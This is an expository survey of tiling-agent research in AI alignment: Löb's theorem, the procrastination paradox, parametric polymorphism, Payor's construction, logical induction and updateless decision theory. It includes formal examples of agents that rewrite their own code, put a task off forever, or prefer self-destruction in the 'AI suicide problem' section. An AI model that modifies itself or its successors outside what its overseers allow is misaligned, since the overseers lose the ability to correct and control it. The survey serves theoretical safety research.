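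No choice of condition can avoid the problem altogether. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. One of these "numbers" can encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, although nobody could ever write the proof down. A theory with only nonstandard models is not true of the ordinary numbers, so some of what it proves is false.

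### The procrastination paradox

These false conclusions can affect what an agent does. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

The agent considers doing nothing. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its own later proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that waiting does no harm. It therefore waits, and because it reasons the same way at every later step, it never presses the button.

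Every version of the agent proves that the button will be pressed at some step, but none of them presses it, which connects the paradox to the theorem that Yudkowsky reported. In a nonstandard model, the button can be pressed at a "step" that comes after all the ordinary steps, so the agent's theory may be consistent even though its conclusion is false in the agent's world.

An agent that reasons in plain ZFC handles the button correctly. It can't trust its later self, so it can't prove that waiting is safe, and it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any workaround has to give the agent enough trust to approve a successor, but not so much that it puts off its work forever. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, points out that Herreshoff's sequence allows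 too much trust. Each agent is confident that the next will achieve the goal, so it is willing to leave the job to that agent.

Some readers have doubted that the paradox matters outside mathematics. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter compared it to a recursive definition with no base case. Every agent passes on the task of pressing a button, and no argument shows that the chain ever reaches an agent that presses it. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent limits how often its successors can pass the task on, the button does get pressed. Another commenter asked for a realistic finite case in which this kind of delay leads to bad actions, and the post's author agreed that the problem comes from passing the task on forever. The author thought that discounting, under which very late events count for almost nothing, would probably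 remove the problem, but was unsure whether people should discount in this way, since it could make a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a fixed time and then dies almost as good as one that goes on indefinitely.

The best defence of the test that the second commenter could give, which they attributed to Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report, was that people see immediately that the agent has to press the button, so a formalism that does not reach that conclusion fails to capture how people reason. This is a fair reason to keep the test even if no real agent will ever face the infinite version. An agent that fails the test has proved something false. Its designers would have to show that its false conclusions concern only infinite futures, which may be no easier than finding a theory that avoids false conclusions.

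### Trust in a limited class of statements

Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that does prove only truths. It avoids the theorem about nonstandard models because each theory contains the soundness schema for the next only for statements of a certain form:

$$\text{for every } t,\ \psi(k,t),$$

where a computer can check ψ(k,t) for any particular k and t. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, there is some definite time at which it fails. The claim that somebody will eventually press the button is not of this form, since no amount of waiting can refute it, so the agent gets no licence to rely on a later proof of it. The indices in the sequence go up, which means that the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely.

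Fallenstein and Soares extended this beyond prohibitions to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Such an agent has to compare two infinite sums, one for the proposed action and one for the fallback, and they rewrote the comparison as a claim about all pairs of cut-off times. For each pair, the action's reward up to one cut-off, plus the most it could earn after that, must be at least as high as the fallback's reward up to the other cut-off. A computer can check this for each pair as long as the rewards and discount factors are computable rational numbers. The reformulation depends on discounting, because otherwise the reward still to come would have no finite upper limit.

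In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares adapted the tiling proof to agents whose environment is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For graphs with a specific structure, he simplified the conditions under which an agent can build a successor like itself. This brings the result closer to ordinary models of decision-making, though the agent must still be able to prove certain convenient facts about its surroundings.

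### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other workaround lets parent and offspring use exactly the same theory. It goes by the name of parametric polymorphism, or later model polymorphism. The theory, T_κ, has an extra symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and its axioms do not settle which. In place of the full soundness schema it has a weaker one:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \left(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi \to \varphi[\kappa-1]\right).$$

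Here φ[κ−1] is φ with every κ replaced by κ−1. If κ is positive and T_κ proves φ, then φ[κ−1] is true.

Suppose the agents' goal is that nothing goes wrong now or in the next κ steps. The offspring will act at the next step, and only after proving that nothing will go wrong then or in the κ steps that follow. The parent considers two cases:

- If κ is positive, the parent may conclude that nothing will go wrong at the offspring's step or in the κ−1 steps that follow it. With the present step, which the parent can check for itself, that covers everything the parent's goal requires.
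- If κ is 0, the goal concerns only the present step, and the parent's own check is enough.

The parent approves the offspring in both cases, without ever knowing the value of κ.

Löb's theorem doesn't make T_κ inconsistent, because T_κ proves only that it is consistent *if* κ is positive, and it can't prove that κ is positive. To show that the theory is consistent, let κ be 0. The new axioms are then trivially true, so the ordinary numbers satisfy the theory. Now suppose the ordinary numbers satisfy it when κ is some number n. Everything T_κ proves is then true with κ equal to n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n+1. By induction, the ordinary numbers satisfy the theory for every value of κ. The designers can therefore choose κ as large as they like and conclude that the line of agents is safe for that many steps.

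The agent also passes the button test, according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*. Put in the same form, the goal is that somebody presses the button now or within the next κ steps. If κ is 0, the button has to be pressed now. The agent can't rule this out, so it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button.

But nobody knows what κ would mean to a real agent. It is a device that makes the proofs work, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose T_κ as a set of beliefs that a rational agent should hold. The idea has also had little outside scrutiny. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, published a set of reviews of MIRI's papers. One reviewer declined to count the idea as a contribution of the paper under review and remarked that it had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. The reply was that it had been peer reviewed for the conference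 where Fallenstein and Soares presented their 2014 paper.

### Copies, notebooks and oneself

By the time of the workshop, parametric polymorphism and a variant of Herreshoff's sequence called the Consistency Waterfall could deal with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers were still dissatisfied, but found it hard to say what was wrong. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* therefore set out harder tests.

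In the notebook problem, an agent that is short of memory proves an important theorem φ and writes it in a notebook. When it later reads the note, it can conclude that it once proved φ, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding φ. It has to find the proof again or do without the result. Most of the designs discussed at the workshop failed this test.

Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should be willing to act on □φ, □□φ, or φ with any number of boxes in front of it, just as it would act on φ. The agent treats the boxed statement as good enough for action but does not add φ to its axioms, because that would make its theory inconsistent. This solves the notebook problem but not the original one. The agent can prove that a successor will have a proof with *some* number of boxes, but it can't prove what the number is, and Weaver's rule applies only to a definite number.

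In another test, an agent facing a difficult decision sees that an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, has chosen action a. The agent could save time by doing the same. Parametric polymorphism doesn't allow this, because it supports trust in a copy's later decisions but not in its choice of what to do now. A commenter objected that an agent shouldn't pass this test, because if a reliable predictor told it that it was about to take action a, it would infer that a must be safe and take it, whatever a was. The summary's author then restricted the problem to copies that had made the decision for themselves. The objection is close to the procrastination paradox, since in both cases every agent relies on checking that no agent has done.

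Workshop participants also discussed the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in future, and may therefore prefer to destroy itself. Agents built on Herreshoff's sequence avoid this only by rewriting themselves slightly at every step. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent leave its code unchanged, but Yudkowsky argued that it still failed the test in spirit, because the agent could trust a later version of itself only because that version was in the future.

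### Payor's construction

The most recent workaround changes what the agent has to prove. James Payor, who works on theorem proving, published it in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*. He credits the basic idea to a forum comment from 13 years earlier.

The designer's program may be offered chocolate, or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. The designer wants it to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors must keep taking the chocolate.

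Payor begins with the obvious design. Call a program *good* if, in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it, every program takes the chocolate. The first version of his program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever it can prove that Y is good. Now show Bot its own code. Since Bot takes the chocolate, it is good exactly when all the successors it accepts are good:

$$\text{good}(\text{Bot}) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{for every } Y,\ \Box\,\text{good}(Y) \to \text{good}(Y).$$

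The right-hand side is the soundness schema again. Suppose Y is a program that refuses chocolate, so "Y is good" is plainly false. If the theory proved the right-hand side, it would prove that it never proves this false statement, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove the statement. Bot therefore can't accept a copy of itself.

Payor's repair is to stop asking for a proof that the successors are good and to ask only that such a proof will exist when each successor arrives. He defines a new property, written here as good*:

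$$\text{good*}(X) \;\leftrightarrow\; X \text{ takes the chocolate, and for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts},\ \Box\,\text{good*}(Y).$$

The new program, Bot*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y whenever it can prove good*(Y). When someone shows it its own code, the question becomes

$$\text{good*}(\text{Bot*}) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{for every } Y,\ \Box\,\text{good*}(Y) \to \Box\,\text{good*}(Y).$$

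The right-hand side is now trivially true, so Bot* proves it and accepts its copy. It also accepts the original Bot and every successor that Bot would have accepted. A program that refuses chocolate fails the definition, so Bot* can't accept it unless the theory is inconsistent.

Bot* proves less than the designer wants to know. If Bot* is good*, each successor it accepts comes with a proof that the successor is good*. Concluding that every program in the chain takes the chocolate also requires believing that these proofs are right. The designer can believe this because they chose a theory they think is sound. Bot* never assumes it, so it accepts successors on weaker grounds than the designer would require.

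The limits of this show up in a successor that Bot* rejects. Payor imagines a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if it can prove that a proof of good*(Y) *exists*. For a designer who thinks the theory is sound, this successor is perfectly reasonable, because if the theory proves that a proof exists then one does exist. But to accept it, Bot* would have to prove

$$\text{for every } Y,\ \Box\Box\,\text{good*}(Y) \to \Box\,\text{good*}(Y).$$

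The left side has one more box than the right, and removing it requires the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, the formula leads the theory to prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory never does.

One commenter objected that because good* appears in its own definition, many different properties might satisfy that definition, and Bot* would then distrust versions of itself built on a different one. The commenter soon withdrew the objection. Löb's theorem, which also causes the original obstacle, implies that all such properties are provably equivalent, so Bot* would not have this reason to distrust those versions.

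Payor acknowledges that the result is narrow. His website lists it as a result about an agent that trusts *a copy of itself* to make future decisions. The repair works because he could add a layer of proof just before another proof search begins, and a messier setting might have no place to add one. The agent could instead use any number of layers, but he expects that to cause other problems. He suspects the underlying problem is that a proof of fixed length is supposed to justify trust in later proofs of any length, and he would like a theory that tracks proof lengths so that such repairs need not be designed by hand.

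The construction also depends on what kind of goal the agent has. Every program in the chain has to take the chocolate itself, so none can leave the job to the next. Replace the chocolate with the button, and call a program *fine* if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably fine. A program that does nothing and hands over to an unchanged copy of itself then satisfies

$$\Box\,\text{fine}(X) \to \text{fine}(X),$$

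and Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that X is fine, although the button never gets pressed. Payor's method therefore suits safeguards that must hold at every step, such as a rule against harming people. For a task that has to be finished at some unspecified time, this direct translation of his condition lets the agent put it off for ever.

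## Do agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle?

The Löbian obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities, but the existing tiling theorems for such agents assume much of the self-trust they ought to explain. Demski has lost interest in agents that act on proofs. In the discussion of *seeking collaborators*, he explains that probabilistic tiling results seem strong enough for the purpose and rely on solutions that look much less suspicious. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes how agents behave better than proving that every action is safe.

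### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If □ₐφ means "I give φ a probability of at least 1 − a", the probabilistic counterpart of the theorem would be that a system can prove □ₐφ → φ, for some a below 1, only if it can prove φ.

Löb's proof relies on a system's ability to check its own proofs: if a system T proves a sentence L, it can also prove that it has done so. A probabilistic system can determine its own probabilities only approximately. If it gives L at least 90 per cent, it can conclude that it gives L at least 89.99 per cent, or any other figure below 90, but not 90 itself. Suppose L is equivalent to "if the system gives L at least 90 per cent, then φ". Löb's argument then leads only to "if the system gives L at least 90.01 per cent, then φ", or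 the same statement with any other figure above 90. This is slightly weaker than L, so the system can't conclude L, and the proof stops.

A counterexample shows that no other proof would work either. Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 ≠ 1, and therefore that it assigns 0 ≠ 1 a probability of at least 99 per cent. If it also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, it can prove that it assigns 0 = 1 at most 1 per cent. It can then prove "if I assign 0 = 1 at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1", because it has proved the first half false. Yet it does not prove 0 = 1. A deductive system can't use the same argument, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

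This removes the argument that an agent cannot trust its equal, but it gives the agent no reason to trust it. The counterexample concerns a statement that the system can already refute, whereas a parent agent needs confidence in conclusions that its successor has yet to reach. Even if the parent trusts its successor's beliefs, it also needs a reason to prefer leaving the successor's choices alone. Armstrong did not offer a tiling result of this kind. His argument also assumes that a system with such probabilities exists, which is not obvious.

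### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot settle on an exact probability for the sentence G, "I give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". If it gives G less than 30 per cent, then G is true and the reasoner ought to be certain of it. If it gives G 30 per cent or more, then G is false and ought to get zero.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found a way out, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski had proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The reasoner that Christiano and his coauthors describe knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but not exactly. For all fractions a and b,

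$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1,$$

where the corner marks indicate that the reasoner is thinking about the sentence φ. Such a reasoner gives G almost exactly 30 per cent. It thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that its probability is a hair below that figure, and if someone asks whether it gives G more than 29.99 per cent, it is certain that it does. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent probabilities of this kind exist. The proof gives no method for computing them, however, and Demski and colleagues do not consider the system computationally feasible.

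Two years later, Fallenstein and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, addressed the same problem for agents that model one another as programs. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer on its own. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, so any definite prediction would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer contradicts the facts.

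With such an oracle, agents can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment. Fallenstein and Taylor showed that when these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. More recently, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to stop the regress in which each player reasons about the other's reasoning.

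Reflective oracles give an agent more foresight than the tiling problem allows. Demski describes them as a sort of "prophecy", because a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily trust it, but the Vingean principle requires trust without that foresight.

### Self-trust in logical induction

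An agent without an oracle must reason about facts that it could work out in principle but hasn't yet. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent that needs some degree of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a computable way to form such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method treats the probability of a statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Trading programs buy and sell these shares while a theorem prover slowly settles statements one by one. The method sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern of error that such a program could exploit must therefore disappear in the long run.

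Under the older standard of rationality, a reasoner's beliefs must not let a bookmaker arrange bets that are certain to take the reasoner's money. That test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the reasoner, and a bookmaker who has worked out every logical consequence of the reasoner's beliefs knows much more. Logical induction sets a weaker requirement, that the reasoner not be *easy* to exploit.

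The same standard applies to the market's beliefs about its own later prices. Let Pₙ be the prices on day n, Eₙ the expectations based on them, and f(n) some later day. In the long run,

$$P_n(\varphi) \approx E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\varphi)\big],$$

which means that the reasoner does not expect its beliefs to move in a predictable direction. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, this is not yet trust. Suppose a reasoner expects to become certain either that φ is true or that it is false, with equal chances, and thinks it will be wrong in both cases. It gives φ 50 per cent today. That matches its average expected belief later, although it has no trust in its later self at all.

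The self-trust theorem excludes such cases. Roughly,

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If the reasoner supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 80 per cent, then under that supposition it gives φ about 80 per cent or more now. The full theorem blurs the threshold, so the reasoner supposes only roughly what its later probability will be. With a sharp threshold, sentences like G would cause trouble again. If φ is "I will later give this sentence less than 80 per cent", then learning exactly that the later probability is 80 per cent or above shows that φ is false.

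This is a probabilistic counterpart of the soundness schema, and a computable reasoner can have it without contradiction. But it holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. The theorem is also only about beliefs, so an agent may consider its successor's judgement excellent and still want to change how the successor will use it.

### Eisenstat's result about choices

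Sam Eisenstat extended self-trust from beliefs to choices in what Demski calls a limited tiling result. The agent is a logical inductor, the kind of reasoner just described, and it chooses between two actions each turn, forever. A known formula assigns a utility to the whole sequence of actions, and the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected utility. It could instead let another program, B, choose its next k actions. Eisenstat showed that for any fixed k, and any B whose actions the agent can efficiently work out in advance, the expected gain from letting B choose eventually falls to zero or below. Because later actions matter less and less, he measured this gain relative to how much the current turn can still affect the utility.

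The proof removes B's turns one at a time:

1. Letting B choose a single action can't help, because the agent already takes the action that looks best.
2. Suppose B is due to choose k + 1 actions. When the last of them comes round, the agent would rather choose it itself, for the same reason as before.
3. A logical inductor's present expectations match what it expects to expect later. So it already prefers that B choose only k actions.
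4. Repeating the argument takes the number down to zero.

The proof assumes that, even after B has been in control for a while, the agent values "whatever I do next" as highly as the best specific action it could take. An environment can violate this assumption by simulating the agent and penalising whichever action the agent chooses. The agent then assigns no value to its own choice, although it assigns some value to each specific action.

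Each step of the argument holds only in the limit, so k must stay fixed. If the period under B's control grows with time, new conditions keep arriving before the old ones have settled. The agent is then like a swimmer who is sure she would reach a distant island if she kept swimming, but stays on shore because she can't be sure at every stroke that she won't give up.

The restriction on B is more serious. The agent has to spell out B's actions beforehand, which takes far too much computation if B reacts to its surroundings or consults the agent's later prices. The theorem therefore covers an agent's trust in itself over a simple rival, but not decisions about a successor of similar or greater ability. Logical inductors are also poor at judging the consequences of things they rarely do, and most agents would rarely rewrite their own code.

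The set-up also cannot represent an environment that responds to predictions of the agent's actions, because the formula takes those actions as inputs. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, like the causal decision theorist who would rather have been a different kind of agent.

### Updateless decision theory

Counterfactual mugging is another problem in which an agent may wish it had a different decision theory. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth

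$$\tfrac12(-10) + \tfrac12(100) = 45$$

dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, under which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason, before the toss, to rewrite itself into one that pays.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it received its observations. Such an agent pays the $10. Since it already acts as it would have committed to act, it should not need to make commitments, and so should not need to modify itself. This argument suggests a tiling theorem, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of one when they wrote *Understanding Trust* in March 2025.

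Dai produced two versions of the theory. Let a policy π assign an action to every observation, let p be the agent's beliefs before any observation, and let u be its utility. Inside an expectation, π* is the agent's own name for its policy, so that π*(o) = a means "I take action a when I observe o". The agent can suppose this without knowing what it will in fact do. UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time:

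$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\big).$$

The difference shows up when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

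UDT 1.0 considers one press while uncertain about the other. If it gives its other instance a probability q of pressing green, then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q). Red is better whenever q is below one third. An agent that starts out pessimistic about its other instance can therefore press red twice and collect $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and chooses green both times. (If the two rounds looked identical to the agent, UDT 1.0 would also press green, because a single choice would then settle both presses.)

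If the pessimistic agent has a soldering iron in the first round, it can press green and also wire itself to press green next time. This guarantees $10, while pressing red earns at most $5, so the agent uses the soldering iron. UDT 1.0 does not tile here, because it has an incentive to turn itself into something more like UDT 1.1.

### Two theorems that assume too much

To prove general results, Demski and colleagues need to compare an agent that modifies itself with one that doesn't. For each self-modifying action $a_m$, they define an ordinary action $\hat a_m$ that looks the same from outside. If $a_m$ is soldering one's own circuits, $\hat a_m$ is a perfect pretence of soldering. For each policy π, they also define an *effective policy*, eff(π), which replaces every self-modification with its pretence and builds the resulting changes in behaviour into the policy. An agent with the effective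 policy behaves outwardly like the original but never modifies itself.

Every tiling theorem seems to need some assumption that the world is fair, because an environment could simply punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues begin with *Policy Fairness*, under which only effective behaviour matters:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_1)=E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_2).$$

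**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

The one-step proof is that every self-modifying policy has an effective policy with the same effective behaviour and no self-modification, so the two are equally good.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so one decision-maker never has to trust another. A powerful agent also could not realistically work out in advance how to respond to every situation it might meet. UDT 1.0 leaves each decision for later, so it comes closer to what the Vingean principle requires.

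For UDT 1.0 they have to exclude cases like the two buttons. Let π₀ be the policy that the agent actually follows, written out in full. *Policy Coordination* requires that for every policy π and observation o,

$$\text{if } E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi)\ge E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_0), \text{ then } E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\pi(o))\ge E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\pi_0(o)).$$

If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The pessimistic button-presser violates this requirement, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse than red.

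**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself.

Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers some self-modifying action on observing o. Policy Fairness implies that eff(π₀) is as good as π₀. Policy Coordination then implies that the action eff(π₀) prescribes at o is at least as good as the self-modification. But that action is ordinary, which contradicts the strict preference.

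The agent trusts itself here only because the theorem assumes it regards its own decisions as good. Demski and colleagues themselves call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### The third theorem, line by line

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Let o be the present observation and ō a different one, which the agent may meet later. The proof refers to two possible responses to ō, both of which the agent knows only by description:

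- J is the response to ō that belongs to the best *pair* of actions, one for o and one for ō, where the action for o must be an ordinary one.
- S is the response to ō that looks best when the agent considers ō *by itself*. This is what UDT 1.0 chooses.

In symbols, with a ranging over ordinary actions and a′ over all actions,

$$J=\arg\max_{a'}\max_{a}E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\big),\qquad S=\arg\max_{a'}E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\big).$$

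The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action $a_m$ changes the response to exactly one other observation, ō. It forces an action ā there, and ā is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, given that one would take the forced action anyway:
$$E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a_m)=E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\hat a_m\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a\big).$$
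- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "I will do J, whatever J is" as from the best pair of specific actions:
$$\max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=J\big)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}\max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\big).$$
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that choosing separately gives the same response as choosing jointly: p(S = J) = 1.
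- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0: p(π*(ō) = S) = 1.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The proof is a chain of comparisons that starts with the value of the self-modification and ends with the value of the best ordinary action:

$$\begin{aligned}
E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a_m)
&= E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\hat a_m\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a\big) &(1)\\
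&\le \max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a\big) &(2)\\
&\le \max_{a'}\max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\big) &(3)\\
&\le \max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=J\big) &(4)\\
&= \max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=S\big) &(5)\\
&= \max_a E_p\big(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\big) &(6)
\end{aligned}$$

Picture a robot that can solder its circuits today so that it will open a certain valve tomorrow.

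1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then opening the valve tomorrow anyway.
2. The pretence is one of today's ordinary actions, so the best ordinary action, combined with opening the valve tomorrow, is worth at least as much.
3. Opening the valve is only one of tomorrow's options, so the best pair of actions is worth at least as much again.
4. The robot now stops naming tomorrow's action and merely describes it as J. By Faith in Joint Argmax, it expects no less as a result.
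5. By Action Coordination, it is certain that J is the same action as S, so it can substitute one for the other.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain that it will do S tomorrow. Supposing something it already believes with certainty changes nothing, so the robot can drop the supposition. The value of today's best ordinary action remains.

Lines 2 and 3 hold for any maximum. In lines 4 to 6, the robot trusts tomorrow's decision while knowing only how it will make that decision. It never works out whether S means opening the valve, so the result at least appears to meet the Vingean requirement.

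An appendix contains an earlier version of the theorem with a stronger coordination assumption, that learning one response never changes which other response is best. This assumption fails in the two-button game whatever the agent believes, because the best press always depends on the other press. Action Coordination can hold there, provided the agent is certain that green looks best in each round considered separately. The newer theorem therefore covers some agents that have to coordinate with themselves, but not the pessimist with the soldering iron.

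### How much the assumptions carry

The result depends mainly on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent's estimate of its future choice's value must be as high as if it knew what that choice would be, though it needn't know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

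Suppose the robot values opening the valve tomorrow at 7, but values "whatever I decide tomorrow" at only 6 because it sometimes miscalculates. It would then gain by soldering today. The assumption excludes this case, even though it is just the kind in which an agent's trust in itself is in question. The inequality also runs in only one direction, so an agent that *overestimates* its later choices still satisfies it. The theorem shows when an agent will leave itself alone, but not whether it should.

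Limited Self-Modification excludes nearly everything people usually mean by self-improvement, because a new successor, or even a modest patch, changes responses to many situations. The formal model is also narrow in assuming that self-modifications always work and that they force fixed responses regardless of the previous policy. Demski and colleagues think a better theorem could relax the limit a good deal, but not entirely if the agent has to learn from experience. An agent that changes itself permanently will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time, so it can't learn whether such changes are good.

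Fine-Grained Fairness can fail even when nobody punishes anything. A UDT agent takes into account that similar agents tend to choose alike. When a person programs a machine to take some action, that choice may be correlated with the choices of other people in similar positions. If a far more capable machine makes the same choice for itself a thousand years later, its choice may be correlated with those of other such machines. The outward behaviour is the same in both cases, but its expected consequences elsewhere differ. The assumption is defensible as a sanity check, since a decision theory that fails to tile even in easy worlds has a serious problem, but it leaves open how UDT behaves in worlds where the assumption fails.

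It is also unclear whether any real agent could have the beliefs that the theorem describes. J and S are defined by expectations and appear inside further expectations, so the agent has to reason about its own probability distribution. The framework of Christiano and his coauthors could make this consistent, but nobody can compute it. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches in preliminary form. For example, the proof of the third theorem uses "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination", which the paper never defines, where it needs Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination.

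### What computational uncertainty still demands

A realistic theorem would have to cover agents that can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty (the older term is "logical uncertainty"), and they want to build on logical induction. But UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that keeps the commitments it would have made before doing any thinking may therefore be acting on beliefs that make no sense.

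They illustrate what they want instead with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega picks a coin with an unknown bias and shows the agent some trial tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. In one version, Omega checks whether the agent would have paid after seeing the same trial tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses the evidence and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. In the other version, Omega averages over all the trial tosses that the agent might have seen. UDT 1.1 then ignores the evidence and pays, since the coin is fair on average.

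So UDT already learns from evidence when it has no good reason not to. The calculation divides into branches, one for each possible observation o:

$$E_p(u\mid\varphi)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid\varphi)\,E_p(u\mid\varphi,o).$$

If a choice hardly affects the probabilities of the branches or what happens outside the agent's own branch, the agent can do what is best in that branch. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that poor initial beliefs do little harm once it has thought for longer.

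But it is unclear what counts as an observation here. Thinking changes an agent's beliefs without new outside evidence, so Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. A logical inductor assigns meaningful probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time. A sentence listing all these probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences, so UDT would have to weigh possibilities to which the inductor assigns no meaningful probability.

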